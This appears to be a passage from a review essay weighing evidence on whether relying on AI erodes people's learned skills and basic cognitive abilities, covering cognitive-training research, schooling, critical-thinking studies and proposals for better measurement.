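Kelly and Risko, who ran the experiments on saved word lists, argue with their colleagues in *Is AI making us stupid?* that AI threatens learned skills but probably not basic abilities. People build and keep skills by practising, so someone who hands the practice to AI will lose the skill or never acquire it. But working memory and attention barely respond to practice, so they should not suffer much from a lack of it.

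This argument depends on research into cognitive training, which uses mental exercises to try to improve general abilities. People get better at the exercises but hardly improve at other tasks. In a case from around 1980, a student practised repeating strings of digits for more than 200 hours and raised his limit from 7 digits to 79. He was a keen runner and remembered many groups of digits as race times. When the researchers switched to letters, he could manage only about six. He had learned a skill for remembering digits without enlarging his working memory. Cash and colleagues cite a 2022 review which concluded that when training does help more broadly, it is mostly because people learn to use their existing capacity more efficiently.

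Too little mental exercise could lower an ability even if extra exercise doesn't raise it. Extra vitamin C does little for a well-fed person, but someone who gets none develops scurvy. The people in training studies already did plenty of reading, planning and talking in their daily lives. If AI took over much of that for years, they would be in a situation that no training study has examined.

The greater worry is about children, and Cash's team leaves that question open. Schooling seems to change general abilities. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob pooled studies of more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of education raises IQ by about one to five points. The Portuguese women who never learned to read were also worse at repeating invented words, which suggests that learning to read strengthens a basic kind of memory. If schoolwork builds these abilities,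 children who pass the work to a chatbot might end up with less of them, but nobody has followed children for long enough to find out.

### Does AI replace reasoning itself?

Critics who reject the calculator comparison usually say, as Swann does, that AI takes over thinking itself. Kelly and Burkell (2025) make this case in the most detail in *A new kind of cognitive tool*. (Dominique Kelly is not the Kelly who studies saved lists.) Unlike Swann, they accept that a satnav already does nearly all of a complex task. They think generative AI is different because it can do the judging and inventing that schools most want to teach. They worry that students who repeatedly hand over such work will not learn to think critically or creatively.

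Kelly and Burkell's fear is compatible with Cash's reassurance. Kelly and Burkell say that people learn critical thinking through instruction and practice, and Cash's team expects learned skills to suffer. Cash's reassurance covers capacities such as holding a phone number in mind, not learned skills such as spotting a bad argument.

The direct evidence that AI weakens critical thinking is poor. *Cognitive Debt*, an anonymous conference submission, cites Michael Gerlich's survey of 666 people. Those who offloaded more of their thinking scored lower on critical thinking, with a correlation of −0.75. That would account for 56 per cent of the variation in scores, which is suspiciously high when satnav use accounts for 3 per cent of the variation in how well people know a place. Weak thinkers may also rely on AI more in the first place.

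*Cognitive Debt* also describes the MIT study of essay writing from the first section. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays alone, with a search engine or with ChatGPT. ChatGPT users showed weaker connections between brain regions, and some signs of this persisted when they later wrote unaided, though only 18 people took part in that last stage. Weaker activity is also to be expected while ChatGPT does the writing, and it is not a sign of damage.

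Some evidence suggests that using AI can improve people's skills, even in tasks that are nearly all reasoning. The philosopher Andy Clark notes that after AI programs began to beat the best players of the board game Go, human players made more original moves. Players study with the programs but compete without them, so they still have to think. Benjamin Lira and colleagues (2025) found that people who practised writing cover letters with an AI tool put in less effort than people who practised alone, but later wrote better letters unaided. They seem to have learned from the AI's examples.

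So a tool that can reason for people does not always stop them from learning to reason. The fourth-grade calculator result, if it was real, suggests that the danger predates AI. Learners are harmed when a tool does what they are supposed to be practising. A calculator can do that only for arithmetic, while a chatbot can do it in almost any subject, so AI gives learners many more chances to skip practice.

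When given the choice, most people seem to let AI do the work. Most of Liu's participants went straight for the answers, and Kelly and Burkell cite a 2025 survey in which 45 per cent of Canadian students said their first instinct with an assignment was to use AI instead of writing a draft. Users also tend to trust the answers. Dolan describes experiments by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave in which people working on puzzles often submitted a chatbot's wrong answer, even when they could earn a bonus for getting it right.

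### Can research keep up with the models?

OpenAI had already withdrawn GPT-4 from ChatGPT when Bastani's team published its results in a journal in 2025. Today's chatbots would rarely give a pupil a wrong answer to the problems that GPT-4 got wrong half the time. This difficulty is worse for studies that run for years, because children followed from age six to sixteen would begin with one tool and end with a quite different one.

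Some findings should still hold as AI models improve. If pupils learn less because they skip the practice, a more accurate chatbot will not help them, and may lead them to skip more. A 2026 meta-analysis, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, found no significant difference in learning between students who used ChatGPT-3.5 and those who used ChatGPT-4, perhaps because their coursework rarely needed the better model. But both are chat programs. An agent that reads the assignment, does the research and hands in the finished work leaves students far less to do, and the experiments described here did not test one.

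In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) points out that usage records show what people do with AI but not whether they could still do it alone. She proposes linking consenting users' records to their results on regular tests taken without AI, and randomly varying whether the AI gives them answers, hints, feedback or an evaluation of their work. This would measure the effect of each kind of help, and the results would still be useful after the model was out of date.

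Calculators did not cause the general loss of arithmetic skills that critics feared. The fear that AI would keep learners from building skills has proved partly correct. No one has properly tested whether AI erodes experts' skills or people's basic abilities.
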